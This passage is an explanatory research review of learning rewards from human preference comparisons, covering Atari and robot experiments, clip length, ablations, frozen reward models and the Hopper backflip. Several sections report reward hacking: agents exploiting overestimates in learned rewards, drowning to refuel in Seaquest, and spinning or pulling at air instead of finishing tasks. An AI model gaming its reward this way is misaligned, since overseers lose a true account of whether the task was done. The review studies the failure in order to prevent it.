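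There is even less evidence about why the method fell short on Space Invaders. Ibarz and colleagues left the game out, so it has no loss comparison and no plots of learned reward. The labels in the 2017 oracle runs were correct, which leaves the reward model and the agent as possible causes. The 2019 method reached 1,033 points from demonstrations that scored at most 600, and its learned reward accurately predicted the scores of play better than the demonstrations. A network can evidently learn a useful Space Invaders reward from the screen, but it is unclear what went wrong in 2017.

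### Seaquest: drowning as a way to refuel

In every setup that Ibarz and colleagues tried, the Seaquest agents failed to surface for air, which limited their scores. The researchers attributed this failure to the removal of episode endings and the small penalty that replaced them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent earns 0.05 per step by shooting. With a discount factor of 0.99, shooting forever is worth 5. Surfacing takes 40 steps without shooting, so the agent loses about 1.7. If drowning ends the episode, the agent loses the whole 5, so it should surface. If the game restarts within the same episode, the agent loses only the penalty that the researchers chose for drowning. With a penalty of 1, the agent does better by drowning and restarting with a full tank.

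The researchers removed the episode endings and chose the penalty themselves, so this part of the failure came from the benchmark's design. Someone applying the method could keep the endings or set a larger penalty.

In Seaquest, a DQN agent can learn to surface when it trains on the real score. *Graying the black box* (2016), a study of what such agents learn, describes one that surfaced when its air became critically low. That agent scored about 5,000, far below the roughly 100,000 of human experts.

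Ibarz and colleagues gave a second reason, and this one is a problem with preference learning itself. Shooting an enemy earns at most 90 points, while rescuing a diver can earn up to 1,000, but only once the submarine brings the diver to the surface. Because labels don't show the size of a reward, the reward model undervalued surfacing with divers. This reason matters most for the runs with human labels, because those runs had no fixed penalty and contractors were told in the 2017 instructions that running out of air was very bad.

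OpenAI's 2017 post seems to contradict this, reporting that agents trained with human feedback "learn to value oxygen in Seaquest". But the evidence was an animation with a bar showing the agent's prediction of how much a person would approve of its current behaviour. The bar could fall as the air ran out even if the agent rarely surfaced. OpenAI's agents also used a different algorithm and may have behaved differently, but the post doesn't report how often they surfaced.

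### When most pairs are ties

Ties are especially common in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents made no progress from preferences alone.

If an agent scores once every 1,000 steps on average, about 2.5% of 25-step clips contain a point, and in about 95% of pairs neither clip does. Only about 25 of the first 500 labels would then give any information about scoring. With 250-step clips, the share of pairs without a point would fall to about 61%.

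Points are rare in the game, which hinders ordinary reinforcement learning too. Short clips add to the problem by making it hard to tell an agent that is about to score from one that is wandering. People can sometimes tell, but when the contractors tried to reward agents that were about to score in Montezuma's Revenge, the agents got stuck.

### Would longer clips have helped?

Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length partly to save labelling time. People needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, while for longer clips the time they took grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in this proportional range. They found longer clips more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

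"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that longer Atari clips were often easier to compare, but its single-step experiment covered only the robot tasks. Showing contractors clips of three or four seconds could have tested the guess that short clips made Q\*bert hard to judge, but the paper reports no such test.

Later experiments suggest that the best clip length depends on which resource is limited. *LEMUR* (2026) presents a method for learning from several teachers with different goals, and tests clips of 50, 35 and 1 steps with 300 queries per teacher. Longer clips gave somewhat better results, possibly because they provide more context, but performance held up with short ones. The number of answers was fixed, so teachers also saw more behaviour when the clips were longer.

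Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, instead fixed the total number of steps that a labeller watches, N. For clips of L steps, they proved that the error in estimating how good a policy is stays, with probability 1 − δ, below

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Here γ is the discount factor and ν is the largest mistake the labeller makes in judging what will happen after the clip ends. Making clips longer leaves fewer of them, which raises the square-root term. It also means the labeller's guess covers events further in the future, which shrinks the ν term. With γ at 0.99, going from 25 steps to 50 raises the square-root term by 41% and cuts the ν term from 0.79ν to 0.61ν.

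Assmus and colleagues found that the best clip length increased with the labelling budget in a test on the simulated Cheetah, where a program supplied the labels. The formula doesn't transfer directly to the 2017 experiments, because it assumes that labellers take the future into account, and the contractors were told to judge only what they saw.

Shorter clips can help when each answer is yes or no. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divided each episode into segments and gave the agent feedback on every one. With yes-or-no feedback, using more segments greatly reduced the reward the agent lost while learning, but it also required more answers. When the feedback was each segment's total reward, using more segments made little difference.

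### Pairs that people cannot judge

People often can't choose between two nearly identical clips that a program could compare without difficulty. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) asked five people to compare 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot. A reference video showed the target posture, and the participants chose the robot that was closer to it in body height and tilt. They answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time for the most closely matched pairs. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty.

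People often recognise when a pair is too close to call, so discouraging that answer loses useful information. But they don't always notice when a clip is misleading. OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. More labels from the same viewpoint would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

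The rule for choosing queries also affects how many pairs a labeller can judge. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated labeller that skipped a pair when the two clips earned similar rewards. On four robot tasks, it could answer only 13% to 32% of the pairs chosen by a method that looks for disagreement between reward models, compared with 36% to 50% for a plain reward model. The paper's own method, which favours pairs whose clips are likely to look different from each other, raised the share to between 47% and 76%.

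Mu and colleagues also had people label pairs on a simulated walking task, in three runs of 100 labels each. With the disagreement rule, people could judge 53% of the pairs and agreed with the true reward on 67% of those. With Mu and colleagues' method, they could judge 63% and agreed on 87%, and the trained robots' reward was about 60% higher.

The 2017 Q\*bert contractors also labelled pairs chosen because the reward predictors disagreed about them, whereas the 2018 follow-up chose clips at random. Selecting by disagreement may have given the contractors an unusually large share of confusing pairs, but no one has compared the two methods with human labels in Q\*bert.

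## Did the learned reward hold up without continuing feedback?

A good score shows that an agent behaves well, but it is weak evidence that the reward model is right, because the score depends only on what the agent does. Suppose two reward models agree about a Hopper moving to the right, but one of them also gives a large reward for lying on the ground and twitching. If the agent never tries twitching, it gets the same score with either model. The fault shows only if an agent happens to twitch, and the large reward then trains it to keep twitching.

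In the main 2017 runs, labels kept arriving during training, so they could correct a fault like this soon after the agent began to exploit it. Christiano and colleagues also tested the method without continuing labels. This test was one of six ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see how much it matters. An oracle supplied the feedback in all six.

### All the labels at the start

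In one ablation, the reward model learned from 700 labels per robot task or 5,000 per game, all collected at the start of training. The ordinary runs used 700 and 5,500, so they differed mainly in when the labels were collected. The early labels were all correct, yet Christiano and colleagues singled out this ablation for its poor performance and reported that it could lead to bizarre behaviour.

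In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. A rally that never ends scores 0, which is better than the −21 for losing every point but far below the 20 that agents reached with labels throughout training.

The researchers' explanation was that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. This could happen in Pong because an untrained agent misses most balls and rarely gets one past the opponent, so its clips presumably contain many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model can learn from these clips that missing the ball is bad, but hardly anything about scoring. An agent that maximises this reward only has to keep the ball in play.

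In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues used the same rally to illustrate a different error. If feedback stops early, the agent keeps exploring, and the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations that nobody has judged. It can overestimate them, which encourages the wrong behaviour. Overestimates are the more general danger, although a model that ignored won points would be enough to produce the rally.

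### Why agents find the mistakes

Labels describe the agent's behaviour at the time the system collected them. Training then changes the policy, and the agent reaches situations that no labelled clip contains. The reward model still predicts a reward for each of them, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. If the prediction is too low, the agent avoids the situation and at worst misses an opportunity. But the agent seeks out situations where the prediction is too high, because it is trained to find behaviour with a high predicted reward.

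The effect can be large even if the reward model is unbiased. Suppose there are 100 unfamiliar behaviours, all worth 0, and the predictions for them are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 2.5 on average, so the model will usually rank a worthless behaviour above a familiar one that is worth 2 and that it values correctly. With 10,000 unfamiliar behaviours, the highest prediction rises to about 3.9. A more thorough search therefore makes the highest prediction more misleading, although the model's average error has not changed.

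New labels correct the learned reward when the agent exploits an overestimate. The agent repeats the exploited behaviour often, so it soon appears in the clips, labellers prefer other clips to it, and its predicted reward falls. In Pong, this correction also depends on the agent occasionally winning a point by accident. An endless rally looks like good play in a 1.7-second clip, so labellers can correct the reward only through pairs in which one clip contains a won point.

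### The other ablations

| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Random queries instead of disagreement | Better than disagreement on some tasks |
| One reward model instead of three, with random queries | Shown in graphs only |
| No penalty on large network weights | Shown in graphs only |
| Single time steps instead of clips (robots only) | Much worse with the same number of labels |
| Each clip's total reward instead of comparisons | Much worse on robots, mixed on Atari |

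The run with a single reward model also used random queries, because choosing queries by disagreement requires more than one model. It is therefore best compared with the run that used random queries and three models, not with the full method.

The weight penalty discourages the reward model from memorising its labels. For each model, Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the labels as a test set and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on this set between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This is a sensible check for memorising, but the test labels come from the same behaviour as the training labels, so it cannot detect errors in situations the agent has yet to reach.

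Predicting total rewards probably caused less trouble on the Atari games because the rewards were limited in size, so the reward model effectively had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative.

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing queries by disagreement brought no gain over random choice and slowed updates to the reward model, so they dropped it. Zhou and Biyik tested newer selection rules on 12 control tasks. Reward models trained on random queries and on selected ones led to policies of similar quality, although the models clearly differed in how well they predicted preferences. The agents learned offline, which may have reduced the influence of the reward.

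All of the 2017 ablations measured the performance of the agent that had trained alongside the reward model. A component could therefore make the reward model much more reliable outside that training run without noticeably changing the results.

### New agents on frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2018. For each of their nine games, they took the reward model from the most successful run with 6,800 oracle labels and froze it, giving it no more labels. They then trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

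The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though they had a fully trained reward from the first step and the original agents had to start with a poor one. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The graphs for these three games show the predicted reward climbing during training while the game score collapses. The agents had found behaviour that earned high predicted reward but few points in the game.

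This was a milder test than the 2017 one because the labels came from a whole training run, not just its beginning. The reward models had been trained on examples of good play, yet they still contained loopholes. But the researchers reported no such collapse in the six games that both studies used, so freezing a reward model is not always harmful.

One cause was the timing of the predicted rewards. A reward model can fit the labels on whole clips and still give part of a reward slightly too early, for instance as the agent approaches a key that is worth points. The agent can then collect that part repeatedly by moving back and forth, as it can with badly shaped rewards. Ibarz and colleagues wrote that this imprecision makes a learned reward exploitable in some games, even if the learned reward matches the score well over longer stretches.

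When labels arrived throughout training, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels contained errors, but these episodes were temporary. Agents persistently exploited flaws in the reward model only when it was frozen. The researchers concluded that online feedback was effective in preventing this behavior, usually called reward hacking, in Atari games.

That conclusion applies to mistakes the reward model makes in predicting the labels, not to labels that themselves favor lower-scoring play. In Breakout, for example, the contractors' labels made it worthwhile to drop the ball, and more labels of the same kind would not have discouraged that.

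### Better agents, worse rewards

The 2018 test took up half a page of a longer paper. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about retraining and what makes it fail.

Their main experiment used the Cheetah robot and 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, which a program labelled with Bradley-Terry noise. They collected the labels in 50 rounds. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied the agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, or about 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each frozen reward model, for a total of 50 new agents. These agents used the same learning algorithm and robot, and the researchers graded them on the true reward.

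More practice between rounds of feedback improved the agents trained alongside the reward model, but new agents trained on the resulting reward did worse. Choosing a setting by the original agents' performance alone would therefore have meant choosing the one that produced the least useful reward.

McKinney and colleagues suspected that the choice of clips was responsible. An agent that practises for longer is already good by the time most of the labelling happens, so most of its clips show fast running and few show the awkward movement between flailing and running. A new agent starts by flailing and has to get through that intermediate stage, for which the reward model has had few labels to learn from. The researchers found that the spread of clips in the two extreme settings fitted this explanation, but they did not test the cause separately.

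In a second experiment, McKinney and colleagues compared a single reward model with the average of five. An agent moved around a 20-by-20 grid, divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and earned reward by staying in the inner room. Because the original agents mostly stayed there, the labels contained little information about the outer room. Some new agents trained on a single model did much better than the original agents, and almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward. With the average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same whether the reward came from one model or five.

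Averaging helps because separately trained networks tend to make different mistakes in places without labels. If one of five models gives an empty corner a reward of 15 and the others give it 0, the average is 3, which may be too little to attract the agent. The three-model ensemble used in 2017 may therefore have had a benefit that its ablation could not detect. Ibarz and colleagues used a single model, which could have made their frozen rewards easier to exploit, although nobody has tested this.

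The evidence has limits because the labels came from a program, the tasks were simple, and longer practice did not hurt the new agents in another small grid world.

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a learned reward cannot train a new agent, the method that produced it is better described as a way of learning policies. The reward model helps during training and can be discarded once the policy is learned. This fairly describes what the 2017 experiments established, which is that an agent can learn a behaviour while a person gives feedback. Christiano and colleagues reported no tests of new agents on their finished reward models, so they did not show that the models had recovered the goal in a reusable form.

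The policy alone is enough for some purposes, but a reusable reward matters to someone who wants to train a stronger agent later or give a different robot the same goal.

### Accuracy on new labels is a poor warning

A reward model can easily pass an obvious check, predicting labels it was not trained on, and still produce bad agents. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They made recordings by adding varying amounts of noise to an expert policy, and a program ranked the recordings by true reward, giving 52,326 comparisons per task.

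| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. The learned reward gave this behaviour an average score of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for agents that had trained on the true reward and usually reached the target. The fault was therefore in the learned reward, since the learning algorithm had found behaviour that scored highly under it.

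The feeding robot shows how a wrong reward can fit the data. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. A reward for reducing the distance to the mouth fits these recordings, but so does a reward for moving in the direction of the mouth without limit. The two agree until the spoon reaches the mouth, after which the second rewards the robot for moving the spoon on towards the back of the person's head.

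In the 2017 experiments, agents learned Reacher from 700 labels, about one seventy-fifth as many as Tien and colleagues used. The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because Tien and colleagues also gave the reward model extra inputs, and removing irrelevant ones such as joint speeds helped a lot. Still, they collected all their labels before the agent began to train, so the reward model could not learn from later labels that spinning was bad.

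*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measures how the damage grows with the amount of search, using robots that plan ahead instead of learning a policy from the reward. At each step, the planner generated 256 candidate sequences of 20 actions, all variations on the actions of a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. The reward model scored the sequences, and the robot carried out the first action of their weighted average. The weights ranged from nearly equal in a gentle search to almost entirely on the highest-scoring candidates in a hard one. The planner used the true simulator to predict what each sequence would do, so it made no errors about the physics.

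The table gives the true reward that the robots earned.

| Task and source of labels | Copied policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 from a crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 from a crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 from a program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 from one person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |

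Hard search did worse than gentle search in every row. On Hopper, it also did worse when the planner had the true reward, so the learned reward explains only part of that loss. The drawer task had the worst result, even though the person's labels for it looked the best. Those labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the person could decide, and the reward model predicted new labels with 97% accuracy. But in 20 attempts with hard search, the robot never opened the drawer and instead pulled at the air about 10 cm in front of the handle.

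Further tests suggested that the problem lay in the 55 pairs the person could not tell apart. When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, the robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 attempts. When they used only the pairs the person had decided, it never opened the drawer. A planner has to choose among candidates that differ slightly, and accuracy on easy pairs is a poor guide to how well a reward model ranks such candidates. One reward model for the drawer predicted 88% of new labels correctly, but its scores for the planner's own candidates correlated only 0.07 with the true reward.

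Bakshi and Bose also proved a limit on how far search can be trusted. If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best k of N candidates, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \text{predicted gain} - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{N}{k} - 1}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's errors across the candidates, and gains are relative to picking a candidate at random. An error that affects all candidates equally does no harm because it doesn't change which ones are picked. With 256 candidates, averaging the best 64 can overestimate the gain by at most 1.7σ, while taking the single best can overestimate it by up to 16σ. These are worst cases, but they illustrate the same point as the invented example with 100 unfamiliar behaviours.

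The most effective remedy they found resembles the online feedback used in 2017. They kept the total at 500 drawer labels but used half of them on clips of the planner's own behaviour, which raised the result of hard search from 504 to 834. Search is not always harmful, since it helped with every number of labels they tried on a task where the robot opened a window.

### When success and failure rise together

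Training on a flawed reward can even improve a robot's success rate while making a particular error more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a frozen, general-purpose reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers instead trained on the simulator's own success signal, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the change in wrong-drawer errors was too small to distinguish from chance.

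The reward model was good at distinguishing successes from failures overall, because most failures were clumsy attempts that achieved nothing. But its accuracy was close to chance at distinguishing the right drawer from the wrong one. Training therefore replaced clumsy attempts with openings of both the right and wrong drawers. On a physical robot, the agents trained on the learned reward opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, up from 8% before training, while successes rose from 11% to 18%.

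Luo and colleagues did not study a reward model fitted to one task with a few hundred comparisons, so their numbers do not carry over to the 2017 experiments. But they show that measured success can rise even when there is a serious fault in what the agent has learned to value. Christiano and colleagues judged their benchmark agents by total reward alone, which could miss such a fault.

### Rewards that could be reused

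Some learned rewards do survive retraining. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started from a reward formula that a person had written and that agents were known to exploit. They trained a network to add a correction to it:

$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = r_{\text{written}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

The correction g depends on the state, the action and the next state. Each round trained an agent on the current reward. A program standing in for a person then compared the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy. When the written formula ranked a pair wrongly, the training mainly lowered the reward for the worse behaviour rather than raising it for the better one. This focused the correction on overestimates, which are the errors that agents exploit.

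The repaired rewards could reliably train new agents from different random starting points. This may be because the written formula still gives sensible values in situations that no label covers, so the network has to extrapolate less. But in a blood glucose control task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse.

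## What did the Hopper backflip demonstrate?

Both companies' announcements lead with a simulated robot doing backflips, which OpenAI presented as a behaviour that is easy to recognise and hard to define. The result showed that a researcher could teach a robot a new movement just by choosing between clips. It did not show that a written reward could not teach the same movement, because OpenAI published a working one in the same post. Written rewards more often fail to capture how well a robot moves than whether it flips, and later work supports OpenAI's claim as it applies to the quality of movement.

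### Three behaviours without a score

The Hopper is a two-dimensional figure with a single leg. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a paper on the Hopper as a benchmark, lists its parts as a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. Motors turn the three joints between them. Christiano and colleagues trained the Hopper with 900 queries, which took less than an hour to answer, and it learned to backflip consistently, land upright and start again. They used the same settings as in the benchmark runs, so about 225 of the 900 queries presumably showed an untrained robot falling over.

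The Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 queries, also in under an hour. In Enduro, the agent learned to keep level with other cars after roughly 1,300 queries and 4 million frames of play, at most 8% of the length of a main Atari run. It stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for "a substantial fraction of the episode", but changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. Enduro's scenery changes with the weather and the time of day, and the reward model's only input was the screen. Perhaps few of the labelled clips showed the later scenery, but the paper doesn't say whether the problem lay in the reward model or the policy.

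The evidence for all three behaviours is video. Christiano and colleagues reported no scores, baselines or assessments by anyone outside the team, though they could easily have used simulator data to count completed flips and upright landings.

The authors gave all the labels themselves. This is reasonable in a demonstration, because the person who wants a backflip is a good judge of whether the robot is doing one. But they also chose the goal and judged the result a success, so the experiment doesn't show how well someone outside the project would have done.

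DeepMind's post gives a different impression. Leike and colleagues wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough to train the system, "including teaching it entirely new complex behaviours", with backflips as the example. That sentence appears to merge two findings: non-experts taught some of the benchmark tasks, in sessions as short as about 30 minutes, but according to the paper, its authors provided the labels for the backflip.

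The contractors' written instructions for Enduro include an entry for an "even mode", in which they were to avoid both passing and being passed, and having no cars around was also fine. Contractors may therefore have labelled some runs of this behaviour, even though the paper attributes the reported one to the authors. The instructions have no entry for the backflip or the one-legged run.

### A written reward for the same flip

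Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for these behaviours. But a footnote to OpenAI's post contains a reward function for the backflip that took two hours to write. Two of the post's three authors, Christiano and Amodei, also co-wrote the paper. The robot trained with this function did flip, but according to the post, the result was "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on human feedback.

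The formula fits on one line:

$$\text{reward} = \text{backroll} \times \left(1 + 0.3 \times \text{height} + 0.1 \times \text{power} + 0.05 \times \text{backslide}\right)$$

| Term | What it measures | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Backroll | How fast the torso is turning backwards | Rotating in the right direction |
| Height | How high the top of the robot is | Turning in the air, not on the ground |
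| Power (vel_act in the code) | Each motor's torque times the speed of its joint, added over the three joints | Driving the joints hard in the direction they are moving |
| Backslide | How fast the robot is travelling backwards | Moving backwards during the flip |

Backroll multiplies the other terms, so a robot that jumps high without turning gets no reward, and one that turns forwards loses reward. To use invented numbers, a robot turning backwards at 6 radians per second with a height of 1.5, a power of 2 and a backslide of 1 would get 6 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.05), or 10.2. At a height of 0.5 it would get 8.4, so the height term is a moderate bonus for getting off the ground.

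The 1 inside the brackets is the most important term. Ignoring discounting, turning speed added up over time gives the total angle turned, so a full backward turn earns about the same from this term (2π, or 6.3) whether it is quick or slow. Rocking backwards and forwards earns nothing from it, because the two directions cancel. The formula therefore avoids the common shaping mistake of rewarding progress without penalizing its reversal.

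The hand-written reward function has no term for landing upright or for posture. Landing affects the reward only indirectly, since a robot that crashes after one flip will struggle to start another. A person comparing clips can prefer the cleaner landing without having thought to mention it, which may be why the version trained on labels looked better.

However, the comparison of elegance is weak evidence. It rests on two animations, and the post doesn't report whether the two robots had the same learning algorithm or amount of practice, or how the two hours went. The coefficients look like the product of trial and error, and another hour spent on a term for landing might have eliminated the difference.

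The formula also isn't quite enough on its own. The benchmark ends an episode when the robot falls, and a backflip turns the robot upside down, so anyone using the formula presumably has to switch off that rule, as Christiano and colleagues did.

### What "hard to specify" can mean

Some goals, such as the backflip, are merely tedious to write down. The simulator already records the quantities needed to define a backflip, and the work lies in finding terms and weights that make the robot learn. The other two behaviours seem similar. In Enduro, penalising the agent whenever it passes a car or a car passes it comes close to the contractors' instructions. Rewarding forward speed and penalising the agent when the wrong foot touches the ground might produce the one-legged run. These are guesses, since the 2017 paper reports no attempt at either, but neither goal seems harder to write down than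 a backflip.

In other cases someone has written a formula, and the agent satisfies it in a way the writer didn't want. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) give an example in *PEBBLE*. The Walker, a simulated robot with two legs, earned the maximum score on a standard benchmark while walking on only one. The researchers used 200 comparisons to train it to use both. Christiano and colleagues had to teach the Cheetah a one-legged gait on purpose, but here it appeared as a fault that anyone could see in the video and no one could detect from the score.

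Nobody knows how to write a formula for some goals, such as cleaning a table. The backflip formula works because the simulator provides the torso's turning speed directly, whereas a robot with a camera gets an image and has no variable for crumbs. Learning from preferences would matter most for goals like these, but none of the three behaviours is a clear example. Enduro comes closest, because the reward model had to learn from the screen which shapes were cars. But a programmer with access to the game's memory could probably have found the cars' positions there.

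Christiano and colleagues demonstrated their method on the backflip, a goal whose reward formula was tedious to write, and suggested that it would also work for goals whose formula nobody can write. This is plausible because the method never uses the formula. But the backflip reduces to a few measured quantities, which also makes it easier for a reward model to learn, so this result is little help in estimating how many labels a less easily measured goal would need.

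### Later backflips

The backflip became a standard demonstration, and researchers found other ways to teach it. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, showed people 0.3 seconds of a backflip video beside a clip of the agent's behaviour. People rated the similarity from 1 to 5, and a network trained on the ratings supplied the reward. The Hopper learned to flip from a video of another Hopper and, in a second experiment, from a YouTube clip of a person.

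The data also illustrate an advantage of comparisons over ratings. An untrained Hopper does almost nothing that resembles a backflip, so a large share of the early ratings were 1. Giving two bad attempts a 1 doesn't distinguish them, but a person comparing them can still prefer the one in which the robot leaned backwards.

PEBBLE needed only 50 comparisons of one-second clips to teach a backflip, an eighteenth of the number used in 2017. The agent reuses stored experience. It also practises reaching as many different situations as it can before anyone compares clips, so the first clips show varied movement instead of flailing.

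The two counts may be for different versions of the Hopper. Lee and colleagues took their movement tasks from a different collection, the DeepMind Control Suite, where the Hopper has an extra body part and joint. *Can we hop in general?* reports that conclusions about algorithms don't carry over from one version to the other.

The evidence was again video, and the authors did the labelling themselves. They also trained the same robots to do variations on a behaviour, such as spinning in opposite directions or waving different legs. One successful flip leaves some doubt about whether the labels or the robot's build determined the result. If a person can reverse the spin by changing the labels, the labels must determine the result.

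Counting flips is harder. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, taught the Hopper a double backflip with 300 human queries. A reward model that used only the robot's current state failed at this, because a robot halfway through its first turn can look identical to one halfway through its second. Their model also uses the preceding steps. OpenAI's formula has the same limitation as the simpler reward model, since it rewards turning regardless of how many turns there have been. A programmer could fix it by adding a counter, but would have to realise that one was needed.

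The Hopper backflip originally served as an example of a goal without a reward function, but it has since become a benchmark with a hand-written one. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) describes experiments in which a program labels clips of the Hopper using OpenAI's backflip reward, which the paper credits to Christiano and colleagues.

### Rewards written by language models

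By 2023, the two hours of programming were no longer necessary. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, gave GPT-4 a short description of the Hopper's state variables and the instruction "Control the Hopper to back flip." GPT-4 wrote a reward function, which the researchers used to train an agent with PPO. They watched 100 backflip attempts and agreed that all of them succeeded. For the front flip, 99 of 100 attempts succeeded.

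GPT-4 may have learned from OpenAI's backflip formula, which had been public for six years, and adapting that formula for a front flip takes little more than a change of sign. But the same method also taught the four-legged Ant to wave a leg (95 of 100 attempts succeeded) and to lie down (98 of 100), and the 2017 post gave no formula for either. Wherever GPT-4's backflip formula came from, a six-word instruction had replaced 900 human answers. People still had to judge the results, and the researchers again did this themselves, although a count out of 100 is better evidence than a selected video.

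People often realize exactly what they meant by an instruction only after seeing a different result. The instruction for the Ant to lie down didn't specify which way up it should be, and the first result wasn't what the user had in mind. After watching the video, the user said which way the torso should face, and a rewritten reward fixed the problem.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, went further on tasks that already had a measure of success. GPT-4's rewards beat rewards written by experts on 83% of 29 robot tasks. Each search ran for five rounds. In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, agents trained on them, and the candidate that scored highest on the task's fitness function became the starting point for the next round. Someone had already defined success in code, and GPT-4 worked out how to reward the steps towards it. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design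 in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that most of this research depends on human-made measures and proposes a system that works without them.

Human judgment still helps when the measure of success is missing or incomplete. Ma and colleagues had a person watch a humanoid robot run and describe in words what to change. They then showed 20 people unfamiliar with the project a video of the resulting agent and one of an agent trained on the best reward from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the agent shaped by the person's feedback, although it ran a little more slowly.

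*ICPL* (2024) reports a similar result for jumping. A minimal measure of a jump would have favoured a robot that only lifts its legs. A volunteer picked the more promising behaviours in each round, which led the language model to write a reward that made the robot bend its legs and lower its body before jumping, as a person does. Of 20 participants, 17 preferred this jump to the best one from rewards written without feedback.

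A comparison from October 2026 shows which requests still cause trouble. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, tested several methods that use a language model to design rewards, all with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their own system, a second model watches videos of each trained robot and describes what is wrong, and the first model revises the reward with a record of earlier attempts to hand. The table gives an accuracy score calculated from the simulator's records. The score has a different definition for different tasks, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. (The Go2 is a four-legged robot.)

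| Requested movement | Eureka | Text2Reward | ROOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 trotting | 79.6% | 78.1% | 86.8% |
| Go2 pacing | 74.9% | 77.5% | 78.4% |
| Go2 cantering | 0.8% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Ant crawling sideways like a crab | 1.8% | 65.2% | 47.7% |
| Ant creeping like a spider | 1.0% | 15.9% | 35.5% |

All three methods did well on the trot, which is defined exactly as diagonally opposite legs moving together, and much worse on moving "like a spider", which has no exact definition. On three of the harder movements, ROOT's average accuracy fell from 51% to 11% without the record of earlier attempts, and to 2% without the video feedback as well. These figures come from repeated tests of one selected policy per task, so they don't show how much the results of a second search would differ. Newer language models may also write better rewards than a 2025 model did.

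On the two Ant tasks, human judges preferred ROOT's robots to the other methods' robots taken together, even though at least one other method had a higher accuracy score on each task. The preference was modest, between 51% and 63% across the three behaviours they judged, but it suggests that people look for more than the timing of footfalls in a crab-like walk.

So the 2017 claim holds in a narrower form. The backflip itself was a poor example of something people can recognise more easily than they can specify, because a researcher in 2017 could write a reward for it in an afternoon, and GPT-4 could do so from one sentence in 2023. People still contributed judgments of quality, such as whether a landing was clean, a run was stable or a jump looked like a jump. *HumanTracker* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid motion, still credits Christiano and colleagues with establishing comparisons as a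 way to learn rewards when people can recognise quality more easily than researchers can express it in a formula. The elegance of the backflip may have been a good example of such a quality.

### Why a backflip is easy to judge

A backflip suits this method unusually well. A 1.5-second clip is long enough for a jump, a turn and a landing, so a labeller can usually see all or much of the flip. Failed attempts are also easy to rank, because half a turn is better than a lean, and a lean is better than standing still. Once the robot has learned to flip, it does so repeatedly, so later clips contain many examples. Cleaning a table, by contrast, takes minutes, and a 1.5-second clip of a moving sponge shows little about whether the crumbs end up on the floor.

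The Hopper also moves in a flat plane, so a camera at the side shows all of its movement, including any mistakes.

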